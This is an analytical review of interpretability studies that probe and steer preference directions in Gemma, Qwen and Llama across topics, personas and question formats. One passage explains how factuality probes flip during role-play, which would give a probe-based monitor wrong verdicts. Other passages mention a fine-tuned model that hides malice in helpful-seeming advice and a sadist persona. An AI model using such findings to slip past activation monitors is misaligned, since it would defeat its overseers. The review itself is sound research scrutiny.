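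A general evaluation would be broader than preference. No one measured whether Gemma would rather work with a true claim than a false one, so there are no utilities to check the probe's scores against. The result is therefore a different kind of evidence from the transfer between topics, where the probe's predictions were compared with the model's actual choices.

The scores may reflect plausibility, or whether the model goes along with the user's message, rather than evaluation. True claims are usually more plausible than false ones. A model also tends to confirm true claims, correct false ones and refuse harmful requests, so a direction that represented going along with the user's message would give high scores to true claims and ordinary tasks, and low scores to false claims and harmful requests.

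The text-encoder baseline weakens the case further. A probe trained on the encoder's embeddings and the same task utilities separates true from false claims about as well as the probes on Gemma and Qwen. At the token that ends the user's message, it separates harmful requests from harmless rewrites better than they do. Gilg and colleagues suggest that training on utilities makes the encoder's probe partly evaluative too. Plausibility would explain the result equally well, and an encoder can represent how plausible a claim is without preferring anything. The two kinds of probe differ more clearly in how their scores change when the model adopts a new persona, so that evidence should count for more.

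One commenter on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggested showing the model two statements about Abraham Lincoln, one of them false, and having it select one, as it now does with tasks. If the probe predicted these selections as well as it predicts choices between tasks, it would be measuring something broader than preference.

### Probes that read judgements of quality

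Researchers who use language models to grade text have found directions that carry over between subjects even more easily. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, show a model two items and ask, for instance, which is more coherent. They then supply the answer themselves, once as "Choice 1" and once as "Choice 2", and record the activations at the final token each time. This gives two vectors, φ₁ and φ₂, whose prompts differ only in the answer. They subtract the average of each kind, which removes the effect of the digits themselves, and the probe reads the difference:

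P(Choice 1 is right) = σ(w · (φ₁ − φ₂))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They train a supervised version on the verdicts of human raters or on known right answers. An unsupervised version uses no labels and takes w to be the direction along which the differences vary most.

These probes predict human judgements of quality and correct answers to reasoning questions, not the model's own choices. A high score therefore shows that the model represents which item is better by someone else's standard.

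Maiya and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-70B on each of six datasets and tested them on the other five. Three of the datasets concern the quality of news summaries and short stories, and three concern common sense, such as picking the ending that fits a story. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Across the 30 combinations of training and test set, supervised probes averaged 0.73 and unsupervised ones 0.83.

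The supervised probes' scores depend heavily on the training data. On MCTACO, a test of reasoning about time, a probe trained on story endings scored 0.96 and one trained on a set of news summaries scored 0.67. The unsupervised probe scored 0.95 whichever dataset it was trained on. Most pairs of unsupervised directions had a cosine above 0.7, ignoring the sign, while the supervised directions were close to perpendicular. Maiya and colleagues think that labels let a probe use features specific to one dataset, which moves it away from a direction all the datasets share.

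Utility probes face the same pressure because they also learn from labels. Gilg and colleagues tried only ridge regression. They trained on 13 topics at once, which reduces the influence of features specific to any one topic. Training a probe on a single topic and testing it on the other 13 would be a harder test, and closer to what Maiya and colleagues did.

The unsupervised probes may succeed because the prompt states the standard and the model applies it, so the probe only has to detect whether the supplied answer agrees with the model's judgment. That agreement can look the same to the probe whether the question is about coherence or story endings. This explanation doesn't extend to Gemma's tasks, because the prompts used for the utility probe contain no question about quality, and any evaluation the probe finds is one the model made without being asked.

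Maiya and colleagues also trained probes on the ordinary parts of LLMBar, a benchmark for models that grade other models' answers, and tested them on the parts designed to mislead the grader. The probes lost accuracy, but on all but one of these subsets they lost less than the model did when it stated its verdict. A probe can therefore match human judgments better than the model's stated verdict does. A utility probe can't have this advantage, because its target is the model's own choice. If something irrelevant in the prompt sways that choice, a probe unaffected by it will predict the choice less accurately.

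## Does the probe follow the model's choices when a prompt or persona changes them?

The probe partly follows the model's choices. When a prompt tells Gemma or Qwen to like or dislike something, the probe's scores shift along with the choices. When a prompt gives Gemma a new persona, the scores move towards that persona's preferences but stay closer to those of the persona used in training.

Changing the model's preferences with a prompt or persona is a stronger test of a probe than changing the topic. A probe may be able to predict choices on a new topic just from what the tasks are like. But when a prompt or persona changes the preference, the task's text stays the same, so a probe that responds only to the task misses the change completely.

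The test still doesn't rule out text matching, because the activations at the end of the message depend on the text of the prompt that changes the preference. A system could learn that "adore cheese" followed by a question about cheddar is a favourable combination without preferring anything. Some of the designs below make such matching harder than others do.

### Prompts that state a liking

The simplest design, from *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, uses eight subjects that were not among the probe's training topics, including cheese, cats, gardening and rainy weather. Each subject has one prompt that states a liking for it, one that states a dislike, and six specially written tasks. For each task, the write-up compares the change in the probability that Gemma picks it with the change in the probe's score.

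The change in the probe's output correlates with the change in the model's choices at 0.95 on the targeted tasks, whose subject matches the prompt, and at 0.65 across all tasks. Gilg and colleagues report that the result holds for both Gemma and Qwen.

The correlation of 0.95 shows that the probe clearly tracks whether the prompt favours a subject, but it is weak evidence that the probe can tell a large shift from a small one. The prompt makes some of the targeted tasks more attractive and the others less attractive, so a probe that gets only the direction right can still reach a high correlation. For example, suppose the true changes cluster around +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each cluster, and the probe's changes do the same but are otherwise unrelated to the true ones. The correlation is then 1/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.92.

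A fuller version of the test refits the utilities under each prompt. The new utilities correlate at only 0.11 with the old ones, so the model's usual preferences barely predict its new ones. The probe's predictions correlate with the new utilities at 0.63 and pick the preferred task in 66% of pairs. Both figures are well below the 0.86 and 77% it reaches without a prompt, but most of its success must come from tracking the changes that the prompt caused.

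### Conflicting likes and a single changed sentence

In the next design, the prompt and the task favour opposite choices. For example, the prompt might express a dislike of cheese while the task is a mathematics problem about cheese, and Gemma usually chooses mathematics problems. Across eight subjects, changes in the probe's output correlate with changes in behaviour at 0.86 on targeted tasks.

A harder variant uses pairs of opposing prompts. One states a love of cheese and a dislike of mathematics, and the other states the reverse. Both prompts mention the same things, so a probe that only responded to the word "cheese" appearing in both prompt and task would give the same score under either prompt. Across 48 such prompts, the correlation is 0.88.

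However, this test counts a task as targeted if it matches either the subject or the task type in the prompt. When the prompt concerns cheese and mathematics, a mathematics problem about cats counts as targeted, even though it involves no conflict. The correlation of 0.88 therefore mixes easy cases with hard ones, and a correlation for only the tasks that match both would be more informative.

The third design changes one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. In one example, the character is either fascinated by TED talks on AI or finds them painfully dull. The probe scores 50 tasks under both biographies. On Gemma, the task that matches the changed sentence ranks first in 36 of 40 comparisons, compared with about one expected by chance. In the other four it ranks second, behind a similar task. On Qwen it ranks first in 26 of 28, and both misses involve the same mathematics problem.

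A good description of the whole text would include the edited sentence, so Gilg and colleagues' claim that a descriptive probe would miss such a small edit is too strong. Both versions mention the TED talks, so the utility probe must at least distinguish fascination from boredom and connect it to the right task. But the text states the feeling and the task explicitly, and a capable text encoder might do the same. The utility probe also identifies the one task that the sentence is about more reliably than it predicts the effects across all 50 tasks, where the correlation between probe changes and behavioural changes is 0.62 on Gemma and 0.63 on Qwen.

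### Seven characters

Full personas are a harder case because they imply preferences about thousands of tasks that the prompt never mentions. Gilg and colleagues tried 15 persona prompts on Gemma and selected a set with clearly different utilities, adding one persona that represents a cluster of similar ones. The final six are:

- **Aura**, an AI that believes it has experiences of its own.
- **A mathematician**, who has no patience for anything without a definite answer.
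- **A strategist**, who wants influence and despises servile work.
- **A contrarian**, who avoids whatever most people would choose.
- **A slacker**, who picks the quickest task.
- **An evil character** named Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake.

The seventh persona is the default assistant, which has no prompt. Telling Gemma that it is a helpful assistant makes little difference to its utilities, which correlate at 0.975 with the default ones.

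The personas' choices differ a good deal. The utilities of the most similar pair, the mathematician and the strategist, correlate at 0.51, while those of the slacker and the evil character correlate at −0.27. One of the mathematician's least preferred tasks is a story in which a dog and a cat become best friends.

Gilg and colleagues trained one probe for each persona and applied it to Gemma's activations under each of the other six, which gives 42 combinations. The probes' predictions correlated with the new persona's utilities at about 0.44 on average. In every combination, the probe's correlation was higher than the baseline, which is the correlation between the two personas' utilities.

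### What it takes to beat the baseline

For the evil character the baseline is −0.146, and the assistant's probe scored +0.243. That baseline assumes a probe without errors, and errors could in principle help a probe that ignored the prompt to beat it. Suppose the predictions never change with the prompt and correlate with the assistant's utilities at r = 0.867. If the two personas' utilities correlate at ρ = −0.146, the highest possible correlation with the evil character's utilities is

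ρr + √(1 − ρ²) √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.37

A probe that ignored the prompt could reach 0.243 only if its errors in predicting the assistant's utilities had a correlation of about 0.75 with the part of the evil character's tastes that those utilities don't explain. This is very unlikely, so the predictions almost certainly respond to the persona.

They may not respond very much. Suppose each persona's utilities are the sum of a part s that both share and a part h on which they are opposed, such as harmfulness:

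u(assistant) = a·s − b·h

u(evil) = a·s + b·h

If s and h are uncorrelated with variance 1 and a² + b² = 1, the two sets of utilities correlate at a² − b². Setting this to −0.146 gives a² = 0.427 and b² = 0.573. Now let the probe predict a·s − k·b·h under the evil prompt, where k is the weight it still gives to the assistant's side of the dispute. Its correlation with the evil character's utilities is

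(a² − k·b²) / √(a² + k²·b²)

The correlation would be −0.146 if the probe had not changed (k = 1) and 1 if it had fully switched sides (k = −1). The observed correlation of +0.243 corresponds to k = 0.44, so on this simple account the probe still favours the assistant's side, with a bit less than half the usual strength. Errors in the probe and the utilities would also lower the correlation, so k can't be determined from this one number, but the positive correlation doesn't require any reversal.

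### A sign flip in one place

A separate experiment measured the disputed part directly. Gilg and colleagues took about 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless rewrite on the same subject. They wrote in a reply that fulfilled the request, so Gemma did not have to produce it, and ran the probe on the token at the end of that reply. The quantity of interest is

Δ = average of (score for the harmful version − score for the harmless version)

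Δ was −4.52 for the default assistant and +1.15 under the evil prompt. This change of sign would be expected if the probe follows an evil character's preferences. Under the Aura prompt, Δ was closer to zero but still negative, so a persona prompt alone isn't enough to flip the sign.

The text encoder received the same conversations, including the persona prompt. Its Δ went from −3.23 to −1.01, which closed the gap by 69% without changing its sign. The gap for the probe on Gemma closed by 125%, enough to change sign. Most of the shift can thus be obtained from the text alone. With a more explicit instruction, a prompt that orders the model to lie, the encoder's scores for true and false statements also change sign.

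The flip for harm occurs only on Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. The gap shrinks towards zero without crossing it at the end of the user's message on both models, and at the end of the reply on Qwen. This complicates the persona transfer results, because those tests read Gemma's probe at the end of the user's message, where it was also trained. Harmful requests were the evil character's favourite topic by far in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, so a probe that fully followed the character would score them higher at that point too. A k between 0 and 1 would produce a gap that narrows but keeps its sign.

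Results on other subjects are mixed. When the prompt gives Gemma a compulsive liar persona, the separation between true and false statements, measured at the end of the user's message, almost exactly reverses, from +1.9 to −1.84. The effects on Qwen are smaller. With political statements, Qwen's scores change sign between a Democratic and a Republican prompt, while Gemma's scores separate the two sides strongly under the Democratic prompt and hardly at all under the Republican one.

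### How much of the training persona remains?

If a probe only partly follows a new persona, its predictions should still resemble the preferences it was trained on. Gilg and colleagues checked this on the 30 combinations that leave out the assistant:

| The predictions' average correlation with the utilities of | |
|---|---|
| the persona the probe was trained on | 0.67 |
| the persona Gemma was playing | 0.43 |
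| the default assistant | 0.38 |

For example, a probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the slacker would typically give scores closer to the mathematician's preferences than to the slacker's. Beating the baseline shows that the predictions have moved toward the new persona's preferences, but the table suggests that they have usually moved less than halfway.

Gilg and colleagues also use these combinations to argue that the probes don't just detect tasks that every persona finds good. After they control for the current persona's utilities, the probes' predictions still correlate with the training persona's utilities at 0.67. They reason that this control would have removed any correlation due to shared goodness. But one persona's utilities measure shared goodness imperfectly, so controlling for them removes only part of it. If shared goodness made up half the variance in every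 persona's utilities and a probe detected nothing else, the correlation would still be about 0.58.

The table provides stronger evidence. Its 30 combinations include every pair of personas in both directions, so a probe that detected only shared goodness would resemble both personas equally on average. The gap between 0.67 and 0.43 shows that the probes learn something specific to the persona they are trained on.

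They found no sign that the assistant's preferences underlie every persona. If a language model were a single hidden agent playing every character, as some people think, all the probes might lean towards the same preferences. After they accounted for both the training persona and the current one, the remaining predictions resembled the mathematician's utilities most, with the assistant, Aura and the strategist close behind.

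Some probes transfer much better than others. The contrarian's probe is the least accurate on its own persona but the most accurate on the other personas, and the opposite is true of the slacker's. A possible reason is that the slacker's tastes depend mostly on how much work a task involves, which is easy to predict but matters less to the other personas. Transfer can also depend heavily on direction. The correlation for transfer from the evil character to the mathematician differs by 0.45 from the correlation for transfer the other way.

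Training the probe on several personas improves its predictions for a new one. With the total held at 2,000 tasks, the average correlation on a new persona rises from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.67 with three and 0.71 with four. The variance explained therefore rises from 24% with one persona to 50% with four. Features peculiar to one character are presumably less useful when the probe has to fit four. The paper gives the same figures for one and four personas as the earlier write-up, which used a different set of personas, so the gain has probably not been retested on the seven described here.

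### Four tests on malicious characters

A character whose preferences oppose the assistant's is the most demanding case, and the results disagree:

| Character | Correlation of its utilities with the assistant's | Score of the assistant's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evil prompt on Gemma, in the paper | −0.146 | +0.243 |
| The same character on Gemma, in the earlier write-up | Negative, value not stated | −0.16 |
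| Misaligned version of Llama-3.1-8B | −0.14 | +0.25 |
| Sadist trained into Qwen-3.5-122B | Not stated | −0.10 |

The first two rows are the most troubling because the probe's scores differ only in sign, for the same model and character. Even with only 250 test tasks, the sampling error would be about 0.06, so chance can't explain a difference of 0.4. The earlier probe was trained on 10,000 tasks instead of 4,000, and used layer 31 instead of 32 and a neighbouring token. For the default assistant, the choice between these tokens changes the correlation by less than 0.01. Average transfer between personas also hardly varies from layer 25 to layer 53. One of these details, or a difference in how the prompt was worded or placed, apparently matters much more for the evil character than for the assistant.

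The earlier score of −0.16 may not be a failure by the paper's own standard, since it would still beat the baseline if the two sets of utilities correlated at, say, −0.4. In the discussion of the earlier write-up, Oscar Gilg said that its probes consistently transferred better than the utilities' correlation would predict. The write-up also found that a probe trained on a milder villain predicted the sadist's utilities with a score of 0.68. Evidently, preferences for cruelty could be read from Gemma's activations along a direction learned from another persona, but not along the assistant's.

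The third row covers personas created by further training instead of a prompt. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to versions that Sharan Maiya and others had trained to be, for instance, sarcastic, poetic or remorseful. The probe beat the baseline on all 11 characters, with the largest gain on the misaligned one, which hides malice in advice that seems helpful. They picked the best of five layers separately for each character, which slightly inflates the result, but a gain from −0.14 to +0.25 is too large to come from that alone.

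The fourth row uses a Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,485 examples, half showing a sadist and half showing harmful medical and financial advice. This sadist model picked the harmful task 78% of the time. A probe trained on it predicted its utilities at 0.71, so a probe could read its preferences. But the probe trained on the assistant scored −0.10 on the sadist, and the probe trained on the sadist scored +0.05 on the assistant.

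Gilg and colleagues call this a clear negative result and suggest that training a persona into the weights may create a preference structure partly separate from the assistant's. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause. They compare the two Qwen scores with the 0.4 to 0.7 typical of prompted personas on Gemma, so both the model and the method differ, and the Llama results show that the probe can transfer to some trained-in personas. They also judge the Qwen scores by size alone, whereas everywhere else they compare scores with the correlation between the persona's utilities and the assistant's. The sadist ranked topics in roughly the reverse order of the assistant, so that correlation may well be far below −0.10. Testing a prompted sadist on Qwen against the same baseline would show whether the fine-tuning is responsible.

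The paper's earlier abstract described preference representations as "largely shared" across personas, while the current one says only that "some preference information transfers" across the prompted personas tested. The newer wording fits the evidence better, because there is a bias towards the training persona and one result changes sign between two versions of the pipeline.

### Preference or compliance?

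All these correlations could hold even if the direction doesn't represent preference. It may instead represent how well a task fits the persona prompt. A cheese task gets a high score under "you adore cheese" because it fits that prompt, and a harmful task gets a high score under the evil prompt for the same reason.

Gilg and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the probe might be detecting compliance with the prompt. The Llama characters have no persona prompt to comply with, yet the probe partly transfers to them. A prompt that expresses a love of mathematics and a dislike of cheese doesn't settle what to do with a mathematics problem about cheese, but the probe still follows the model's choices. The probe was also trained without any persona prompt, so nothing in training rewarded it for detecting compliance, though they concede that a compliance feature might still correlate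 with the assistant's preferences. Their other replies rely on steering. For instance, they can steer the evil character into choosing a helpful task, against its prompt.

The Llama result is the best reply about prediction because it removes the prompt. The argument from conflicting instructions is weaker. A model could comply with both instructions to some degree and add up the results, and a probe that detected compliance would then track the sum. Many of the tasks in that test also involve no conflict.

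A prompted preference and compliance with the prompt nearly always predict the same choice, so they can be distinguished only when the model resists its instructions. Gemma sometimes does. When asked under the evil prompt what makes a meaningful life, it refused to play a sadist and recommended empathy and learning. If it also picks the helpful task in some pairs under that prompt, a probe that follows preference should score the helpful task higher in those pairs, and one that follows compliance should score the harmful task higher. The choices already collected under the evil prompt may include enough such pairs to test this.

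Even then, one could object more broadly that the direction might represent what suits the role the model is playing, whether that role comes from a prompt, from training or from the conversation so far. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on instruction-following or on how prominent a task is in its context.

### Directions that flip during a conversation

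Preference isn't the only thing whose direction seems to depend on the role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied directions for factuality and ethics, mainly in the same Gemma-3-27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each answer already filled in, and trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones at the "Yes" or "No" token. If φ is the probe's score, the margin over a set of questions is

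margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

and a negative margin means that false answers look more factual than true ones.

In the first experiment, a user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model gives two reversed answers. The margin then turns negative for new science questions, and a direction for ethics flips in the same way. Gemma's accuracy on general facts falls from 99% to 12%. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had found the answer expected in context, which is normally the true one. They retrained it on data that included opposite-day examples, so that it had to identify true answers under both conditions.

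The retrained probe did better, but it still gave wrong results under role-play. It was tested on two replayed conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model explains the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe's margin stayed roughly the same on general facts but turned negative on questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia. Gemma's own accuracy also fell, from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions and from 78% to zero on the chakra questions. When a script had two copies of a model argue for and against being conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side the model was taking. The margin moved much less after science-fiction stories that were clearly fiction.

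Such a flip is a failure in a factuality probe, because the facts haven't changed and a monitor based on the probe would give the wrong verdict, but it counts as a success in a preference probe, because a new character really does choose differently. Since factuality probes flip too, a readout that changes with the persona can't by itself show that a direction represents preference. A direction that represents what the current role calls for would flip in both studies. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, so it is unclear how common such flips are in ordinary use. The flips were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

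Retraining the factuality probe with opposite-day prompts made it robust to those prompts, but not to a long role-play. A utility probe trained on four personas may likewise handle a fifth that is also described in a paragraph at the start of the message, but still misjudge a character that develops over many turns.

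## Does a direction learned from one type of question work in another?

The persona tests, like the earlier ones, tested whether the probe could predict choices between tasks, so it is unknown whether it would also predict ratings or open answers. A limited search found no study that trains a utility probe on one type of question and tests it on another. Tang and colleagues trained a probe on emotion words and used it to order left-wing and right-wing political beliefs, which changes the topic but not the type of question.

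Someone could test this directly, with little compute, by asking Gemma to rate the 1,000 test tasks and correlating the ratings with the probe's scores. The probe scores each task from a prompt that contains only the task, so the scores don't depend on the question that follows. If the ratings correlate at ρ with the utilities fitted to choices, and the probe's errors are unrelated to the type of question, the ratings should correlate with the scores at about 0.867ρ. A much lower correlation would mean that the probe measures something specific to choices. A stricter test would put the rating question before the task in the prompt, so that the question could affect the activations.

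The existing evidence is indirect. It comes mostly from steering, sometimes on a type of question that wasn't used to find the direction. Steering shows what a direction can influence, but not whether the probe's scores would match the model's answers to the new type of question.

### An axis shared by two-option answers and ratings

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) come closest to a direct test in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements on contested subjects, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model answered A for support or B for oppose in one version, and rated its support from 0 to 9 in the other.

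They didn't fit utilities or train a probe. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most and needs no labels. If h is the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, the first principal component is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

Var(v · h)

Lu and colleagues computed v separately for each layer and each type of question. The vectors for the two question types were most similar at layer 28 of 48, where their entries correlated at 0.761. If this correlation is treated as a cosine, the angle between the two axes is about 40 degrees, so moving along one also moves about three quarters as far along the other. A statement's position along the axis correlated at 0.892 with the model's answer.

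Lu and colleagues then steered the model with the axis from the two-option version. This changed its 0–9 ratings of the same statements. It also changed how the model judged the sentiment of news headlines, by a similar amount whether the model chose between two letters or gave a rating. When the model evaluated a debatable claim in its own words, steering changed both its conclusion and the argument leading up to it, although the arguments got worse at high steering strengths. They also repeated the main tests on eight models, and in each one the axes from the two formats correlated at more than 0.7.

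Part of this success comes from the set-up. The experiment used only steering strengths at which the average answer moved steadily in one direction in both versions of the value task, which guaranteed a steady effect on those ratings. The headlines were not used to choose the strengths, so the results on them are better evidence.

The larger problem is that the axis may not represent preference. It also separates true from false claims about the order of the alphabet, and Lu and colleagues call it the "valence-assent axis" because it seems to combine what is good with what the model agrees to. Steering along it shifted choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on neutral pairs like "apple" and "banana", which a utility scale would also have to rank. However, Lu and colleagues added the axis equally to every token, so it could favour one word only if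 the two already differed in how positive they were. The result for neutral words therefore doesn't show that the model has no preference between them.

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) derived directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories the model wrote, and showed that the directions influence its text. Like the axis in Qwen, these emotion directions don't come from choices between options.

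### Steering choices on Gemma

With a direction learned from choices, Gilg and colleagues can control Gemma's choices almost completely. They add the preference direction at every token of one task and subtract it at every token of the other:

x ← x + c·n·ŵ for the boosted task

x ← x − c·n·ŵ for the suppressed task

Here ŵ is the preference direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and c is the strength. At c = 0.06, each push is 6% as long as a typical activation vector, and the model picks the boosted task about 99% of the time. At c = −0.06, which reverses the pushes, it picks that same task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same length has no effect.

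These two figures measure the same result, because a model that picks the boosted task rejects the suppressed one. Without steering, the boosted task would win about half the time on average, so steering adds about 49 percentage points. The effect is still very large, and it holds for pairs of harmless tasks, pairs of harmful tasks and mixed pairs.

The test was not fully independent. Gilg and colleagues chose the layer using 50 pairs and measured the effect on 150 others, but 38 of the 150 contained a task from the first set. They also chose the maximum strength after seeing the results. These two problems may slightly inflate the figure, but they can't account for most of it.

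Pushing only one of the two tasks has about half the effect of pushing both. When both tasks are harmless, Gemma never chooses a task that is suppressed at high strengths, but boosting a task makes Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most ordinary tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise their value.

The steering test already involves one change of format. The probe learned its direction from prompts with a single task, at the token that closes the user's message, but the direction also works when applied to the words of tasks shown in pairs. The type of question is still the same, because the utilities used to train the probe also came from choices.

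### Why the earlier effect was so much smaller

The first attempt to steer Gemma, in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, moved choices by only about 17 points. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* | Gilg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 31 | 23 |
| Pairs | 300 on which Gemma's choices varied | 150 balanced between harmful and harmless tasks |
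| Strength | 3% of the typical activation length | 6% |
| Effect | About 17 points | From about 1% to 99% |

The choice of layer is probably the main reason. When Gilg and colleagues tried steering at 20 layers, it worked best between layers 17 and 26, peaked at 23 and collapsed above 35. The earlier write-up steered at the layer where the probe predicts utilities best, which is layer 32, and most of the steering effect is gone by then.

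Most of the prediction results come from a different direction than the one used for steering. Each layer has its own probe, and Gilg and colleagues steer with the probe from the layer they steer at. Directions from neighbouring layers are similar, but those from early layers are close to perpendicular to those from late layers, and the directions stay similar across layers only from about layer 26 onward. The claim that "the preference vector" both predicts and controls choices is therefore about several related vectors.

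The selection of pairs is more complicated. The earlier experiment used pairs on which Gemma picked the first task between 20% and 80% of the time, which should have been easy to sway. But that figure pooled both orders, so it included pairs on which Gemma simply chose by position. Suppose steering adds 1 on the probit scale. For a pair on which Gemma is truly undecided, the probability of picking the boosted task rises from 50% to 84%. If Gemma instead has a position effect of 3 on the same scale, the average over both orders rises only from 50% to

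(Φ(4) + Φ(−2)) / 2 ≈ 51%

A sample with many such pairs would make the direction look much weaker than it is.

### Ratings and open answers

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* also contains the only experiment in this line of work that uses a direction learned from choices to steer ratings. Gemma rated 200 tasks one at a time, in three response formats. Steering moved its ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good", which is the best evidence that the direction affects more than choices.

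However, it worked in only two of the three formats, and only at some tokens. Adding the direction at the words of the task had no noticeable effect. Adding it at the token that opens the model's turn, or while the model wrote its reply, raised the ratings fairly steadily. For choices, steering works at the words of the task, so the direction doesn't act the same way in both types of question.

The effect of steering where the answer begins also has a simpler possible explanation. The direction may make Gemma more likely to write "good", whatever it is rating. One could check this by having the model name the task's faults, or by reversing the scale so that 1 is the best score. If the direction raises the model's evaluation of the task, steering should lower the score on the reversed scale.

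A similar check would help with choices, by asking Gemma which of two tasks it would rather skip. If the direction represents preference, Gemma should name the boosted task less often, but if it only makes a task more prominent, Gemma should name the boosted task more often.

Steering had mixed effects on open-ended answers. The earlier write-up reports no strong effect on questions such as "how do you feel?", but its sample was small. Gilg and colleagues later found clear effects at layer 25. In their examples, Gemma rated its willingness to do a task, on a scale from 1 to 10, as 0 under negative steering and 12 under positive steering. Both answers are off the scale, which suggests that steering does more than adjust an ordinary rating.

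They also tested whether the direction has a fixed meaning in open-ended answers. On questions that asked the character to reflect on itself, positive steering under the evil prompt raised a judge's rating of how evil the text was from 3.14 to 4.9. For the default assistant, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength, so the direction evidently doesn't represent evil itself. They interpret it as amplifying whichever persona is active, though they show this with only a few personas and report ratings for only two.

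### Steering other personas

Steering across personas is much easier for choices than for open answers. Gilg and colleagues steered all six prompted characters with the direction learned from the default assistant. The average probability of picking the boosted task rose from about 0.05 to 0.95, and the smallest change for any character was 0.81.

The evil character is the best test of whether the direction represents compliance with the persona prompt. If it did, boosting either task in a pair of one harmful and one harmless task should push the character towards the harmful one, since choosing harm complies with the prompt. Instead, the character picks whichever task is boosted, including the harmless one.

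In a variation, the researchers moved the persona prompt to an earlier message and had the assistant reply "Understood." before presenting the two tasks. The probability of picking the boosted task still ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 when the persona and the tasks shared a message. The effect doesn't depend much on where the persona prompt appears, although both versions ask for a choice between two tasks.

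### Where Gemma stores its choice

Activation patching may explain why the right place to steer depends on the question. Researchers copy some of a model's activations from a run on one prompt and paste them into a run on another. If the answer changes, the pasted activations contained information that the model uses.

Gilg and colleagues patched the token that closes the user's message. Suppose Gemma prefers writing a story to filling in a spreadsheet, so it answers "Task A" when the story is listed first and "Task B" when the spreadsheet is. They copy the activations at the closing token from the second run into the first. If Gemma now answers "Task B", the closing token was carrying its choice of position.

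Across every possible pair of 100 tasks, patching all layers at once flipped 56.9% of the choices. When only one layer was patched, the flip rate was near zero up to layer 24, above half from layer 28 to 34, and near zero again at layer 35, apparently because the rest of the network had already used the token's information by then.

Together with the steering results, this suggests that Gemma evaluates the tasks at their own words in layers 17 to 26, collects the result at the closing token over the next few layers, and has retrieved it from there by layer 35. Steering at a task's words in layer 31 would then mostly come too late, which fits the small effect on choices in the earlier experiment and the lack of any effect on ratings. Steering near the start of the reply could still change the answer. A good test of this account would be to steer at the task's words in layer 23 and see whether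 the ratings change.

A follow-up by Gilg and colleagues comes closest to changing the format within such an experiment. Patching flipped about 84% of the selected cases when the two prompts differed only in order, and about 75% when they also renamed the options from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2". The closing token must therefore carry more than the letter of the answer. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, patching flipped only about 31%.

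They conclude that the token carries both a position, which accounts for the 31%, and the identity of the preferred task, which accounts for the other 53 points. This doesn't fit the design as they describe it. In the example, the copied activations come from a run in which Gemma chose the story in second position. A signal for the second position would make Gemma switch to the spreadsheet, but a signal for the story would make it stay with the story. When the same two tasks appear in reverse order, position and identity always point to opposite answers, so identity can't be what produces the extra flips.

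At least some of the drop has a simpler explanation. A position signal can flip a choice only if the model would otherwise have picked the other position. Reversing the order of the same two tasks usually ensures this, but with unrelated tasks it is true only about half the time. If the test included all such pairs, a signal that flips 84% of choices between reversed tasks would flip about 42% between unrelated ones, even if it were equally strong. The observed 31% is lower, so the tasks may still matter, but by much less than 53 points.

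Patching also replaces all 5,376 entries of the activation vector at a token, not just the vector's component along the preference direction. The 75% figure shows that Gemma's stored choice persists when the labels change, but not that the choice is stored along the preference direction.

### How a direction can control choices without being necessary

When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction at every token, Gemma still made its usual choice on 98% to 99% of pairs, as the first section described. Removing the direction should have disrupted Gemma's choices if the model depended on it. The result isn't due to a poor choice of layer, because the removal included layer 23, where steering works best.

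Redundancy is one explanation. Suppose Gemma stored each task's utility in ten places, each with its own direction, and later layers added up all ten. For tasks with utilities of 1.0 and 0.5, the first task leads by 0.5 in each place and by 5 in total. The results of the three tests would be:

- **Reading.** A probe that reads one of the ten places predicts the utilities perfectly.
- **Removing.** Deleting that place reduces the lead from 5 to 4.5, and the choice stays the same.
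- **Steering.** Subtracting 3 from the first task in that place and adding 3 to the second changes the lead to −1, and the choice flips.

Utilities can be read from the direction, and steering along it can change the model's choice, but the model doesn't need the direction to make the choice. Steering works because a push of 3 is several times larger than the utilities themselves.

The same pattern can arise without any redundancy if the probe's direction only partly matches the one the model uses. Let v be the direction that later layers read, let w be the probe's direction, both of length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. If the model's activations have a component s along v and nothing else that overlaps with w, then

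steering by k along w changes the signal by k cos θ

removing w leaves a signal of s(1 − cos² θ)

If the probe's direction w has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction the model uses to choose, 30% of a steering push along w acts on the choice, but removing w takes away only 9% of the signal. A large enough push will therefore control the choice even though removing w hardly affects it. The probe can still predict well if little else varies along w.

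These explanations are compatible, and both imply that a successful steering test is weak evidence of how much the model normally relies on a direction. It would help to compare the size of the push with how much activations naturally vary along the direction. Gilg and colleagues instead compare it with the length of the whole activation vector. In a space of 5,376 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically 1/√5376, or about 1.4%, of that length. If the preference direction is similar, a push of 6% is more than four times the usual component along it.

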